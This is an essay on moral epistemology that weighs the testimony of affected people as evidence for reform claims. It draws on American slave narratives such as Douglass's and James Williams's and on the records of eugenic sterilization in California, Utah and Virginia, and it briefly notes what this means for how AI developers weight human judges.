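# Testimony of affected people as evidence for or against moral reform claims

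## What can the testimony of affected people show about a moral claim?

Arguments about whether a practice is wrong often draw on testimony from the people who live under it. How much that testimony should count is a question in moral epistemology, the study of how people come to know moral truths. It is also a historical question, because some reform campaigns relied heavily on the testimony of affected people and others went ahead without it.

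In the summer of 1841, a little under three years after leaving slavery, Frederick Douglass spoke about the life he had escaped at an antislavery convention on Nantucket, Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society recruited him as a lecturer that night, as he recalls in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpt from Chapter XXIII of My Bondage and My Freedom*. In October 1936, the medical staff of Pacific Colony, a California institution for people whom the state classed as feebleminded, reviewed a sixteen-year-old girl's file and voted unanimously to sterilize her. Her parents refused consent, but in February 1940 the director of the state's Department of Institutions approved the operation against her wishes and theirs (Lira and Stern 2014, *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization*). The surviving records don't show whether surgeons carried it out. But California institutions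 sterilized about 20,000 people under the same law, and *Racialization and Reproduction* (Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues 2023) found that recommendation forms filled in by officials were the main means of authorizing compulsory operations.

Both scenes belong to the history of reform. The abolitionists wanted affected people to speak publicly, while the eugenicists could complete their procedure whatever the person affected said.

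The question matters to developers of AI systems, who pay or invite people to judge a system's outputs and then train the system to produce more of what those people favor. The developers' choice of judges, and the weight they give each one, therefore affects how the system answers moral questions. Developers have a reason to seek out affected people if those people judge a practice more accurately than others do. Otherwise, giving their judgments extra weight could make the system's answers worse.

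### Who is affected, and what counts as testimony

An affected person is someone whose life a practice or a proposed reform changes directly, whether by harm, by benefit or by the loss of a choice. This includes a slaveholder, because abolition would take away the labor he lives on. Much of the recent philosophical literature focuses on a narrower group. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that people outside a marginalized group should normally defer to its members when they speak about their experience of being marginalized. David Borman, a philosopher whom Chamberlain criticizes on this point, would include everyone whom a policy actually or potentially affects. This report uses the wide definition because the narrow one comes close to settling in advance whether the oppressed are better witnesses than other affected people.

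A reform claim is a claim that a society should end an existing practice because it is wrong, or should introduce a new one. The term does not imply approval. "Slavery should end" is a reform claim, and so is "the state should sterilize the unfit", which eugenicists put forward as applied science. Lira and Stern describe the eugenicists as members of Progressive-era elites, usually with ties to scientific, educational and municipal reform.

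Testimony is whatever affected people tell others about the practice or the reform, in speech or writing. It includes patients' protests against sterilization. Eugenic Rubicon's *Turning People into Paperwork* describes a collection in which some of these protests survive alongside the official paperwork. Actions can also reveal what a person thinks without being testimony. The girl at Pacific Colony escaped the day before the staff met about her for a second time. Her escape is good evidence that she did not want to be there, but it is not a statement, and her view of the operation can only be inferred from it. Her parents' refusal was a statement, but of their own view rather than hers.

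### Report, preference and verdict

A single piece of testimony can contain a report of what happened, a statement of what the speaker wants, and a judgment about what is right or wrong. People often fail to distinguish these, which causes much confusion about the value of testimony.

Testimony can report what happened to a person or express what that person wants, and *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of each. In 1928 a teenage girl told her local religious leader that a family member had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her. She entered the Utah State Hospital, where doctors diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilized her. After her release the leader conceded that another relative had probably been selling her for sex. Forty-five years later a teenage boy at another Utah institution learned that the staff had scheduled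 him for sterilization, and he objected violently because he wanted to have children.

Chamberlain gives a more everyday example of a verdict. He was teaching philosophy in an English prison in 2022 when a prisoner remarked that in several years inside nobody had offered him a boiled egg, and that this was a real injustice. The claim that nobody had offered him an egg is a report, which the kitchen could confirm or deny, while the claim that this was an injustice is a verdict. The remark also implies a preference, that he wanted an egg. Chamberlain believed both the report and the verdict, although he admits that he still cannot fully explain what the injustice consists in. Accepting a moral judgment because a particular person makes it, without grasping the reasons oneself, is called moral deference. Some philosophers find it troubling in a way that taking someone's word about what the kitchen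 served is not.

Frederick Douglass's sponsors had their own reasons for separating the work of describing slavery from that of judging it morally. One of them told him, "Give us the facts, we will take care of the philosophy."

Any one of the three can be sound while another fails. In 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society published the life story of a fugitive named James Williams, then retracted it when Southerners challenged its authenticity. Trent (2013), in *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave*, established that Williams had lived in slavery and had altered his story to mislead pursuers. The book was unreliable as a report, but the verdict that slavery was wrong had never depended on the details of one man's life.

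People can describe a loss accurately without showing that it was unjust. Chamberlain considers a group of men who complain of unjust discrimination because women are taking their jobs. Their account of what they have lost may be accurate, and there is no reason to doubt that they want the jobs. But the women deny that anyone has wronged the men, and Chamberlain thinks that outsiders should trust the women.

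A person can also judge a practice wrong and still want to keep it. In a letter reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, the Virginia politician Patrick Henry praised the Quakers for their effort to abolish slavery, but admitted that he owned slaves he had bought himself. He wrote that he was drawn along by the inconvenience of living without them, and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." Henry would therefore count among those who kept slavery going if we counted what affected people wanted, but among its opponents if we counted what they judged right.

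A written statement may also not express a preference at all. The historian Alexandra Minna Stern told Wheeling, in *It's Time for California to Compensate Sterilization Patients*, that California institutions often required consent to sterilization before releasing a patient. Patients would have had a strong reason to sign whether or not they wanted children.

The general point can be put as a ratio of probabilities. A piece of testimony T supports a claim C to the extent that people would be more likely to give T if C were true than if C were false:

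P(T | C) / P(T | not C)

Suppose that 90% of the patients who wanted the operation would have signed the form, and that 80% of those who did not want it would also have signed, because signing was the way to get out. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so a signature is very weak evidence that a patient wanted the operation. The same reasoning applies to silence. Lira and Stern remark that California, which sterilized more people than any other state, never had an organized group of victims demanding an apology. If people whom doctors had labeled feebleminded expected nobody to believe them, many would have kept quiet whether or not they thought the state had wronged them, so their silence is weak evidence that they had no complaint.

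The distinction between reports, preferences and verdicts also clarifies how testimony bears on a moral conclusion. A reform claim normally rests on a factual premise about what a practice does to people and a moral premise about whether anyone may do that to them. Reports bear on the factual premise, and they can be decisive where defenders of the practice have denied the facts. They do not supply the moral premise. For example, a true report that surgery hurts does not show that surgery is wrong. A preference matters to the extent that overriding it would itself be a wrong, which varies greatly. The Utah boy's wish to have children concerned his own body, while the men's wish to keep women out of their jobs concerned other people's lives as much as their own. A verdict bears on the conclusion directly, but it is evidence only to the extent that there is reason to think the speaker judges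 such matters well.

### Three cases with different shapes

The debates over slavery, eugenic sterilization and women's suffrage put affected people in quite different positions.

The enslaved could describe in detail the practice they had lived under, and their testimony supported the reform claim. That agreement limits what the case can show, since they may have been right because affected people tend to be right, or merely because they happened to support a good reform. The aftermath of abolition is more informative because freed people and abolitionists sometimes disagreed. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, where freed people contested the terms on which they would now work. She concludes that their participation produced greater freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments from principle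 would have.

Sterilized people were subjected to the reform itself. Thirty-two American states passed sterilization laws, under which institutions sterilized more than 60,000 people. California's law let the superintendents of its institutions decide whom to sterilize, and Stern told Wheeling that the state could proceed even if both the patient and the parents refused. A patient who objected was therefore testifying against a reform, which makes it possible to separate the value of being affected from the value of agreeing with reformers. However, before the operation a patient could say only what she wanted or feared, and by the time she could report its effects, nobody could undo it.

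In the debate over women's suffrage, campaigners and legislators asked women whether they wanted the vote, and women organized on both sides. Those who had never voted could describe life without the vote but not with it, so much of what they said consisted of preferences and judgments about the reform. Extending the vote to all women would give it to those who had said they did not want it as well as those who had demanded it. Advice to listen to affected people is incomplete when those people disagree.

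### The yardstick problem

Anyone who says that the enslaved were right and the eugenicists were wrong is judging past positions by moral views that are widely shared today, and those views may themselves be mistaken.

Nearly everyone now believes that earlier moral standards were wrong. Tabery and colleagues note that in 1947 eugenicists praised Utah for sterilizing a far greater share of its residents than any other state, calling this an "important achievement in public health". Anyone judging testimony by that standard would have counted the patients' objections as errors. A medical journal's 1913 survey of the first state laws was titled *Progress in Sterilization Legislation*. "Progress" may have meant little more than that legislatures were passing bills, but the title is a reminder that people living through a change can mistake it for an improvement.

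Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, observes that three hundred years ago very few people thought slavery morally wrong. She agrees that the change since then is great progress, but she wants a sign of progress that does not assume current beliefs are correct. She does not think the success of a social movement can be that sign, because movements are not progressive in themselves. She proposes evaluating the process by which a society changed its norms, an approach Anderson (2023) outlines briefly in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. If the society changed them through learning or discovery, that is a reason to believe the outcome is progress. She names two such processes: the reduction of bias, and "experiments in living", in which people try out a new social arrangement and find out how it works.

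This answer is promising but hard to apply to testimony. Anderson holds that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when all affected parties can take part. It would be circular to count abolition as progress because freed people took part in shaping what followed, and then cite abolition to prove that affected people are worth hearing. A related worry is that people today presumably condemn slavery partly because fugitives described it, so some agreement between the testimony and the moral standard they now use was there from the start.

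Some judgments about who was right don't require a moral standard. Whether the girl in Utah told the truth about her family is a question of fact, and so is whether the eugenicists' theory of heredity was correct. Tabery and colleagues describe how it became clear during the 1940s and 1950s that human genetics gave no scientific rationale for eliminating disability or crime by sterilization. Utah's legislature responded in 1961 by dropping the requirement of a hereditary defect and allowing institutions to sterilize people whom officials judged unlikely to make fit parents. A eugenicist and a critic could in principle have settled their disagreement about heredity by looking at the evidence. Whether to sterilize people for being unfit parents depended much more on what one thought the state should be allowed to do to them. A historian who says the patients were right about that is relying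 on his own moral judgment.

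## How was the testimony of enslaved people heard and checked?

American abolitionists put much of their effort into establishing facts that could be checked without a moral standard, such as whether an overseer in Maryland had shot a man. They did this because most white northerners knew slavery only from a distance and its defenders denied that it was cruel. Former slaves could describe it from experience. But southern courts would not convict a white person on a Black witness's word, and many northerners also doubted such testimony, so abolitionists had to find ways to show that a fugitive's story was true.

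### The record and its gaps

A great deal of this testimony survives. The literary scholar John Sekora, in *Black Message/White Envelope*, counts nearly 100 narratives published separately as broadsides, pamphlets or books between about 1760 and 1863. From about 1830, antislavery periodicals also printed well over 400 shorter accounts, some only a paragraph long. A federal commission gathered about fifty more in 1863, and at least sixty-seven former slaves published book-length accounts of their lives between the end of the Civil War and 1900. In the late 1930s, the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal program, collected 2,194 interviews with people born in slavery.

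The early narratives contain little protest. Briton Hammon's, published in Boston in 1760 and usually considered the first by an American slave, is an adventure story about shipwreck and captivity that ends with a happy reunion with his master. Hammon promised to relate only "Matters of Fact" and to leave the reflections to the reader because of his low station in life. Printers were also eager for the confessions of condemned Black criminals, which make up the largest group of narratives from the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. One printer admitted that he had worded a condemned man's thoughts more elegantly than the man could. The lack of protest in these books does not show that the narrators had few complaints about slavery, since they could reach print only in forms that white printers wanted to sell.

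After 1830, the antislavery societies wanted to hear enslaved people's complaints. At its first convention, in 1833, the American Anti-Slavery Society called for former slaves to work as traveling speakers, arguing that most northerners would not otherwise hear the victims' side.

The abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison explained in his *Preface* (1845) to Frederick Douglass's first book that no court in the slave states could convict a slaveholder or overseer of an outrage against a slave on the testimony of Black witnesses, whether slave or free. A murder on a plantation might have dozens of witnesses, none of whom a court would accept. The small number of convictions is therefore weak evidence that such crimes were rare.

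People still in slavery could say almost nothing in public. "There comes no voice from the enslaved," Douglass said in a lecture that he reprinted with his second autobiography in 1855. The literary scholar Nick Bromell, in *That Strange, Mysterious and Indescribable*, thinks Douglass was admitting that freedom had changed him so much that he could no longer speak as the man he had been. A simpler reading is that enslaved people had no means of addressing the public. On either reading, the published testimony comes from people who had left slavery, and they may have differed from those who remained enslaved.

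### How Douglass's *Narrative* earned belief

Douglass had lectured for nearly four years before he published a book. He recalls in *My Bondage and My Freedom* that listeners had begun to doubt that he had ever been a slave, because he did not talk like one. His *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass*, published in May 1845, gave many details that a doubter could check, including his birthplace, the names of his owners, and the names of the men he accused of crimes. Garrison pointed out in the preface that these statements "may easily be disproved, if they are untrue."

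A man inventing his life would have had good reason to leave such details out, since any white resident of the county could have exposed him. The names were therefore evidence of his honesty even before anybody checked them. They also put Douglass in danger, because his former owners could use them to find him. Anderson-Davis (2023), in *Frederick Douglass in the British Isles (1845–1847)*, describes self-preservation as the most pressing reason for the lecture tour that followed. Douglass spent nineteen months in Britain and Ireland, spoke more than 300 times, and left as a free man.

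White sponsors also vouched for him, as they did for most fugitives who published. Sekora lists what they wanted to know: whether the person existed, had really been a slave, gave the right names and dates, and would represent the cause well. By about 1837 abolitionists had a standard set of questions for interviewing fugitives, and they warned one another against believing too easily, since some Black people who had not escaped from slavery posed as fugitives. An English editor assured readers that the narrator Moses Roper had come through "the ordeal of the most severe examination." The man who introduced Henry Bibb's narrative testified that he had watched Bibb, also a fugitive, write parts of it.

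Letters vouching for a narrator are good evidence that he existed and wrote his own book, but much weaker evidence about what happened to him on the plantation. Garrison declared that Douglass had exaggerated nothing, but he had first met Douglass at the Nantucket convention and had seen nothing of Douglass's life in slavery.

Readers also judged testimony by its style. The historian John Blassingame's *Introduction to Volume Two* of Douglass's autobiographical writings shows that reviewers of the period took plain prose as a sign of sincerity and distrusted ornament. The *North American Review* complained that the editor of one slave trader's memoirs had embellished them until they read like a romance. But plain prose is easy to imitate, so it can't have been much evidence of sincerity.

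The most useful check came from an enemy of Douglass, A. C. C. Thompson. He was the son of a doctor and slaveholder at St. Michaels, Maryland, who owned a farm near that of Edward Covey, for whom Douglass had been made to work. According to an editorial introduction transcribed on FromThePage, Thompson published a letter in the *Delaware Republican* calling the *Narrative* a collection of lies. He defended the character of Thomas Auld, one of Douglass's owners, and described Douglass as "a recreant slave." He also defended Thomas Lambdin, a St. Michaels man whom Douglass had portrayed unfavorably. An editorial note on FromThePage quotes him as saying that Lambdin was "too good-natured and harmless to injure any person but himself."

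Garrison's newspaper, the *Liberator*, reprinted the attack that December, presumably because it confirmed parts of Douglass's account. Thompson conceded that Douglass had been a slave by calling him a recreant one, and his defense of Auld and Lambdin conceded that they were real men who lived where Douglass had placed them. Douglass answered in a public letter, which was reprinted as far away as Ohio. Hardy-Butler (2018) edited both men's letters in *Douglass' Reply to A. C. C. Thompson's 'Letter from Frederick Douglass'*. The introduction on FromThePage concludes that the exchange confirmed the events in the book and helped its sales, which reached about 30,000 copies by 1853.

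"Confirmed" is too strong for some of those events. Thompson's letter established who Douglass was and that several of the people he named existed, but not how they had behaved, which was what the two men disagreed about. Harriet Lucretia Anthony, the great-granddaughter of Douglass's first owner, Aaron Anthony, is a better witness on that question. In her annotated copy of the second autobiography, cited in a note on FromThePage, she recalled that Covey "was really noted for his cruelty and meanness." She was reporting his reputation rather than something she had seen, but she had no obvious reason to side with Douglass against her own family's neighbors.

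Estate papers support another part of the book. Douglass described the cruel treatment of a young woman, whom editors have identified as his cousin Henny Bailey. The records summarized on FromThePage show that Aaron Anthony valued her at fifty dollars in 1826, less than half his valuation of the younger Frederick, and that Auld inherited her. They support Douglass's account that she existed and that Auld owned her, and they suggest that her owners thought her of little use as a worker, but the reader still depends on Douglass for evidence of the abuse itself.

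### Facts from the witness, argument from the sponsors

Douglass's sponsor John A. Collins, general agent of the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society, offered to take care of the philosophy if Douglass would supply the facts. Garrison would also whisper to Douglass to tell his story. Douglass found that he could not always obey. He was reading and thinking, and he later wrote, "It did not entirely satisfy me to narrate wrongs; I felt like denouncing them."

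The sponsors' division of labor had some merit. Any white abolitionist could argue that slavery was wrong, but only someone who had lived under it could describe it from experience, and audiences badly needed that description. Lewis Clarke, a fugitive from slavery, added to his 1846 narrative a list of questions that people kept asking him, including how much food slaves received, what clothes they had for a year, and whether owners often separated families. A speaker who kept to such questions may also have seemed less partisan than one who denounced slavery. But someone in Clarke's audiences also asked for his moral judgment on whether it was right to run away without paying for himself.

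Sekora thinks the arrangement gave the sponsors far too much control, and concludes that "the voice of the narratives is a white voice." The sponsors decided in advance what a slave's life should contain, and the topics of their questions became the chapters of the books. In an 1838 letter to the abolitionist Theodore Weld, Angelina Grimké was already confident that fugitives could tell "many a tale of romantic horror." The sponsors were much less curious about what happened to fugitives after they reached the North.

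Frederick Douglass wrote his own book, and even dictated narratives contain things that the sponsors would not have chosen. Blum (2021), in *American slave narratives as autoethnographic paradigm*, discusses Mary Prince, who had been a slave in Bermuda and whose story Thomas Pringle published in London in 1831 to turn English opinion against slavery. Prince called her early years in one household "the happiest period of my life" and said that she had loved her mistress. The text then explains that she was too young to understand her condition, a remark that Blum attributes to the person taking notes. Blum looks for passages that surprise the reader but seem ordinary to the narrator, on the theory that they reveal the narrator's own view. The happy memory is also credible because an antislavery editor had no motive to invent it. Blum is less convincing when he attributes single phrases to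 Pringle because they sound like a white abolitionist. Prince had lived under slavery and could have reached the same thoughts herself.

Witnesses who may only report facts cannot object when their sponsors draw the wrong conclusions from them. The clearest example is Douglass's disagreement with his former sponsors. Garrison held that states should end slavery by leaving the Union and forming a new nation with a purified constitution. In an 1855 speech that Bromell analyzes, Douglass replied that this plan would leave the slaves, who had no arms, no leisure and no means of acting together, to face a white population twice their number that was used to ruling and ready for war. His argument about strategy rested on knowledge of how slaves lived.

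James McCune Smith, who introduced Douglass's second autobiography, similarly connected Douglass's experience to his reasoning. He said that Douglass reasoned by induction, comparing particular cases he had observed and then generalizing from them. Having been a slave does not by itself make Douglass right about the Union. Readers can assess his argument for themselves, but only because he had stopped leaving the argument to other people.

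### The James Williams case

In early December 1837, a fugitive calling himself James Williams came to a stable near Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and offered to work as a house servant or coachman. Wingert recounts in *A "Doubtful Character"* that a group of Black men took Williams aside, told him they could tell from his speech that he came from Virginia, and got him onto a wagon to Harrisburg. He was to continue to Philadelphia and avoid speaking on the way to any white man who did not dress and talk like a Quaker. He eventually reached New York, where he told his story to leading abolitionists, and the poet John Greenleaf Whittier wrote it down.

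The American Anti-Slavery Society published *Narrative of James Williams* in 1838. In the book, Williams is a faithful servant in Virginia whose master takes him to Greene County, Alabama, with about 200 other slaves. The master has promised to bring him home but leaves him there under a violent, hard-drinking overseer. After several years, Williams runs away and travels for months through the Deep South.

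Soon afterward John Beverly Rittenhouse, a newspaper editor in Greene County, denounced the book as a "lying abolition pamphlet." He objected that no slaveholder with the name Williams gave had recently moved to the county, and that there was no record of 200 slaves arriving there. Williams lost support. Whittier, by then the editor of the *Pennsylvania Freeman*, wrote that he still believed most of the story, but that "our cause needs no support of a doubtful character." The Society withdrew the book, and for most of the next two centuries historians treated it as a fraud.

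Hank Trent's research, which Wingert summarizes, showed that Williams was really Shadrach Wilkins, a slave from Essex County, Virginia. His owner sold him south after Wilkins was implicated in a plot to poison a neighboring planter, for which two other slaves were hanged. He was held in Dallas County, Alabama, not Greene County, and escaped in October 1835. He then joined a white con artist named James B. White, and the two traveled as master and slave. In one town after another, White sold Wilkins and then helped him escape, and the two men kept the money.

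The scheme collapsed in Baltimore in April 1836, when White sold Williams to a slave trader and Williams confessed. White went to jail. Williams went back to his owner's family, who sold him again, and a new owner bought him in New Orleans. In January 1837 he escaped up the Mississippi on a steamboat by posing as a waiter. He turned up in Cincinnati that fall and in Carlisle a few weeks later, now claiming to have escaped overland.

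Rittenhouse's check showed that the events could not have happened in Greene County as the book described them, but people were wrong to conclude from this that Williams had never been a slave. Wingert notes that fugitives with something to hide routinely changed names, dates and places to avoid recapture. A false place name in a slave narrative is therefore strong evidence against the story as printed but much weaker evidence against the narrator's claim to have been a slave, because fugitives and impostors both had reasons to lie about where they came from.

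Douglass earned belief by giving real names, but this worked for him because he had allies who could get him across the Atlantic. A fugitive without that protection might have had to choose between staying safe and being believed.

But fear of recapture doesn't explain everything that Williams changed. He also hid the fraud with White and replaced the poisoning charge with a tale of an obedient servant whose master had deceived him. That tale suited the abolitionists well, since slaveholders liked to present themselves as the kindly fathers of their slaves. Wingert thinks that Williams understood what his listeners wanted. His real life was also powerful evidence about slavery, since dealers had repeatedly bought and sold him and he had escaped twice, but it made him much harder to present to the public as an innocent victim. Even so, he worked real experiences into the invented plot. For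 example, his description of going for weeks without hearing his own voice came from events he had lived through.

### Evidence from the slaveholders' own newspapers

In 1839, the year after the Williams affair, the Society published *American Slavery As It Is: Testimony of a Thousand Witnesses*. Theodore Weld and Angelina Grimké compiled much of it from southern newspapers of the previous two years. Sekora describes the book as 224 densely printed pages of visitors' accounts and newspaper items, arranged under headings such as iron collars, brandings and gunshot wounds.

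The method avoided the problem that had ruined Williams's book. A reader who distrusted fugitives could not dismiss a southern newspaper on the same grounds, and anyone who suspected a misquotation could look up the issue. Southern editors also had no wish to help the abolitionists, so if a slaveholder's newspaper reported that an owner had branded a slave, he probably had. When critics accused the compilers of hunting for horrors, the abolitionists could reply that southerners were printing these stories themselves.

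Garrison borrowed the technique for his preface to Douglass's *Narrative*. Douglass had described two killings of slaves that led to no arrest, and Garrison added a Baltimore newspaper's report of a young man in Charles County, Maryland, who shot a slave for disobeying an order and then stayed undisturbed at his father's house. The report makes the two killings Douglass described much harder to dismiss as absurd, though it does not prove that they took place.

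A collection of this kind can't show how common the cruelties were, because Weld and Grimké were looking for the worst cases. It also leaves out what the victims thought. It won over skeptical readers partly by accommodating their prejudice, giving them white witnesses so that they did not have to trust Black ones.

### The historians' dispute

After the Civil War the slave narratives lost their readers, and professional historians came to distrust them. Ulrich B. Phillips, the most influential skeptic, wrote in 1929 that the narratives had received "so much abolitionist editing that as a class their authenticity is doubtful" (quoted in the Frederick Douglass Papers' *Statement on Editorial Method*).

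Sponsors did edit the books and had a cause to advance, as Phillips said, but planters also had interests, and historians did not throw out their records. Kenneth Stampp, whose 1956 history of slavery argued against the idea that slaves had been content, observed that emotion or outside pressure had compromised almost every kind of witness. The sensible response is to check particular claims against other sources. Sekora reports that two generations of historians, including Blassingame, did this and established the narratives' factual reliability. The Douglass editors also trace the people and events he mentions through independent records.

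Other historians accepted that Douglass was truthful but thought him too unusual to represent most slaves. Gilbert Osofsky answered in 1969 that an exceptional writer could teach readers a great deal about the ordinary people around him, and that excluding exceptional people would exclude all strong autobiography. This is a fair defense of Douglass as an observer, but it does not show how many slaves lived as he did.

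Kneebone (1975), in *Sambo and the Slave Narratives*, tackled that question by looking at the lives of thirty-six narrators on whom historians leaned heavily. Blassingame had drawn on narratives in *The Slave Community* to argue that life in the slave quarters gave people the psychological support to withstand their masters' power, and he maintained that the narrators took readers "behind the curtain" into that life. Kneebone calculated that 72% of his evidence from such sources came from the thirty-six. They were not typical slaves:

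| Background of the thirty-six narrators | Number |
|---|---|
| Spent childhood in the North or the border states | 34 |
| Worked as house servants | 16 |
| Spent an important part of their lives in towns or cities | 13 |
| Were allowed to hire out their own time | 10 |
| Learned a trade as apprentices | 8 |
| Worked as field hands for their whole time in slavery | 1 |

The thirteen who had lived in towns were 36% of the group, whereas only 13% of American slaves lived in urban areas, according to the 1850 census. Kneebone also found that historians had quoted carelessly. Douglass wrote that one song about leaving soon meant escape to the North for him and his five companions, but death and heaven to some other singers. Blassingame left the other singers out when he shortened the quotation, which made escape look like the song's general meaning. Blassingame's evidence that slaves on Douglass's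 "plantation" were as loyal as brothers in fact described a worn-out farm with five workers, one of them free.

Kneebone's figures do not support Phillips's charge, because a narrator can be truthful without being typical. The way in which the thirty-six were untypical probably made slavery look milder than it was. Charles Ball, whose book gives the fullest account among them of a large southern plantation, reported that whipping was far more systematic in the cotton states than in Maryland. (Some scholars still doubt that Ball was who he claimed to be.) Other kinds of selection made slavery look harsher, since people who fled were presumably unhappier than many who stayed, and sponsors preferred dramatic suffering. Any estimate of how often a typical field hand was beaten would need to correct for both biases, and nobody knows by how much.

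The narratives corroborate one another, but less strongly than a simple count of books would suggest, because they were not fully independent. Suppose that each account is twice as likely to mention family separations if they were common as if they were rare. Ten fully independent accounts that all mentioned them would together favor "common" by a ratio of 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000 to 1. But sponsors asked many of the narrators the same questions, narrators read each other's books, and Blassingame lists Weld's compilation among the works that shaped Douglass's early idea of autobiography. The narratives' agreement is still useful evidence, especially where they name different owners in different states.

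### What a slave could safely say

Defenders of slavery often claimed that slaves were content. James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina slaveholder and politician, told British readers in the 1840s that the chains and lashes in abolitionist pictures existed only in the imagination. Anderson-Davis notes that Douglass answered him with physical demonstrations during the British tour. The claim that slaves were content was harder to refute this way, because slaves did tell people they were content. Audiences asked Lewis Clarke whether slaves didn't often say they loved their masters very much.

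A slave's statements about a master have to be judged by what would have happened to the slave for saying anything else. Sekora describes owners who sent spies into the fields to ask, as if out of idle curiosity, how kind the master was. A slave could not know whether a friendly stranger would report the answer to the owner.

Because slaves were afraid to complain, praise for a master was weak evidence of contentment, just as a signature on a consent form was weak evidence that a patient wanted to be sterilized. The same fear made a complaint strong evidence of discontent. Suppose that ten of every 100 discontented slaves would have risked complaining to a stranger, compared with one of every 100 contented slaves, and that all the others would have called their master kind. Praise then favors contentment by a ratio of only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, while a complaint favors discontent by a ratio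 of 0.10 / 0.01, or 10.

Slaves' behavior could mislead a slaveholder as easily as their words could. Blum cites Douglass's remark that slaves sang to ease their suffering, although the songs sounded merry to their owners. Solomon Northup, a free Black man whom kidnappers sold into slavery, wrote that it was hard to conceive how "servilely" slaves would cringe before a white man's look. He thought they did so because they had been brought up in fear. When he planned a revolt on a ship carrying him south, he and two other kidnapped freemen did not dare trust anyone else on board, including the other slaves, whom a watching planter might well have called content.

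Not every happy memory should be explained away. Mary Prince told people who wanted to hear about cruelty that she had loved her mistress, so fear of an owner can't account for it. But she was describing her feelings about one woman, and she did not say that she had wanted to be owned, which is the stronger claim proslavery writers needed.

Former slaves still faced pressure as witnesses when they were interviewed in the 1930s. They were also elderly, and Kneebone reports that only 16% of them had reached the age of twenty-one by 1865. The historian C. Vann Woodward pointed out that most had therefore known slavery as children, before they faced its full discipline, and at an age that old people tend to remember fondly. He also warned of skewed sampling and other serious distortions. One likely distortion is an interviewer effect, in which people's answers depend on who is asking. In the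 segregated South, a former slave had more reason to be careful with a white interviewer than with a Black one. A man who told a white visitor that his old master had been good to him may have had a kind master, been too young to see the worst of slavery, or thought it unwise to say anything else.

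## Why were sterilized people not heard, and what did they say when asked?

Abolitionists sought out former slaves because they needed their evidence, but the officials who sterilized patients in American institutions saw no need for their patients' testimony. They thought the case for an operation depended on a patient's diagnosis, family history and prospects outside the institution, and that a doctor could assess all of these without asking what the patient wanted. Two promoters of sterilization did survey former patients in the 1920s and found that most had no complaint. But the promoters wanted that answer, and some of the patients had good reason to give it.

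### Where a patient could speak

California's first sterilization law, which the legislature passed in 1909, was one paragraph long. As Wellerstein (2011) describes in *States of Eugenics*, it set out a short procedure:

1. The superintendent of a state hospital or home, or a prison's resident doctor, formed the opinion that sterilizing an inmate would benefit his or her "physical, mental or moral condition."
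2. He then brought in two state officials, the head of the hospital system and the health board's secretary, and all three examined the case.
3. If any two of the three agreed, they could go ahead.

None of these steps required anyone to speak to the patient. The legislature replaced the law in 1913 and later widened the grounds for sterilization, but it kept this procedure. In practice, the state approved operations based on a short letter from the superintendent. Wellerstein also found cases in which officials changed a patient's diagnosis to make an operation easier to authorize.

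Pacific Colony's own rules required the board of trustees and a clinical psychologist with a doctorate to approve each sterilization, according to a University of Vermont history of the program. By the 1930s the medical staff met to discuss each patient and voted. The superintendent then asked a parent or guardian, not the patient, to sign a consent form, and wrote to the Department of Institutions for permission. The law did not require the signature, and Lira and Stern think the department may have asked for it to protect against lawsuits.

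Because superintendents had wide discretion, a patient's chances of being sterilized depended heavily on who ran the hospital. By 1950 Sonoma State Home, the state's main institution for people with intellectual disabilities, had sterilized 5,530 people. Fred Butler, who ran it from 1918 to 1949, had made sterilization one of his first priorities. Agnews State Hospital was also large but had sterilized only 799 people by then. Leonard Stocking, its superintendent until 1931, held the unusual view that heredity had little to do with mental illness. Wellerstein sees no sign that Stocking held back out of respect for patients' wishes.

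Virginia's 1924 law looked much fairer. According to a State of Minnesota history of sterilization laws, it required the institution's board to approve the operation, required a guardian and a hearing for the patient, and allowed appeals to the courts. The superintendent of Virginia's State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded had pushed for the law partly to protect himself. He had been sterilizing residents for years when a court warned him in 1918 that he was personally liable, because no statute clearly allowed it. After the law passed, he went to court to make sure it would protect him.

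The patient in that case was Carrie Buck, a young woman who had become pregnant after a rape and whose mother also lived at the Colony. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion that officials had "scrupulously" followed the law's procedures and that "three generations of imbeciles are enough," meaning Buck, her mother and her baby daughter.

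Holmes was checking whether the required steps had taken place, which is a poor test of whether anyone had heard Buck. A hearing produces evidence for the patient only if someone involved tries to bring it out, and this case existed because the superintendent wanted a ruling in his favor. Such a hearing could leave out evidence like Buck's rape. Lira and Stern found that California officials treated births outside marriage as a sign of feeblemindedness. A pregnancy that resulted from rape was evidence of a crime against Buck and had no bearing on her intelligence, but Holmes's remark about three generations doesn't allow for that explanation.

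Hearings can protect patients even if nobody listens closely. In the early 1950s California's legislature added notice, a hearing and an appeal to the process for approving sterilizations, and operations fell from 255 in 1951 to 51 in 1952. The historian Alexandra Minna Stern, whom the Minnesota history quotes, thinks the extra work deterred doctors from applying. That can't be the whole explanation, since Wellerstein dates the start of the steep decline to 1949. But if Stern is even partly right, the new process spared some patients because it made more work for doctors, not because patients had persuaded anyone.

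### How a diagnosis discredited a patient in advance

Paul Popenoe, a biologist who promoted sterilization, explained in 1928 that California institutions never asked for the patient's own consent, because an insane or feebleminded person was "legally incompetent." That rule concerns who may authorize an operation. A person who can't legally consent may still give useful evidence, as a small child does when a doctor asks where it hurts.

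Many officials discounted the testimony of people diagnosed as feebleminded. Miranda Fricker introduced the term testimonial injustice for cases where a listener gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who the speaker is. The prejudice in this case came with the diagnosis. If a woman objected to the operation after a doctor had classed her as feebleminded, the doctor had already dismissed her judgment.

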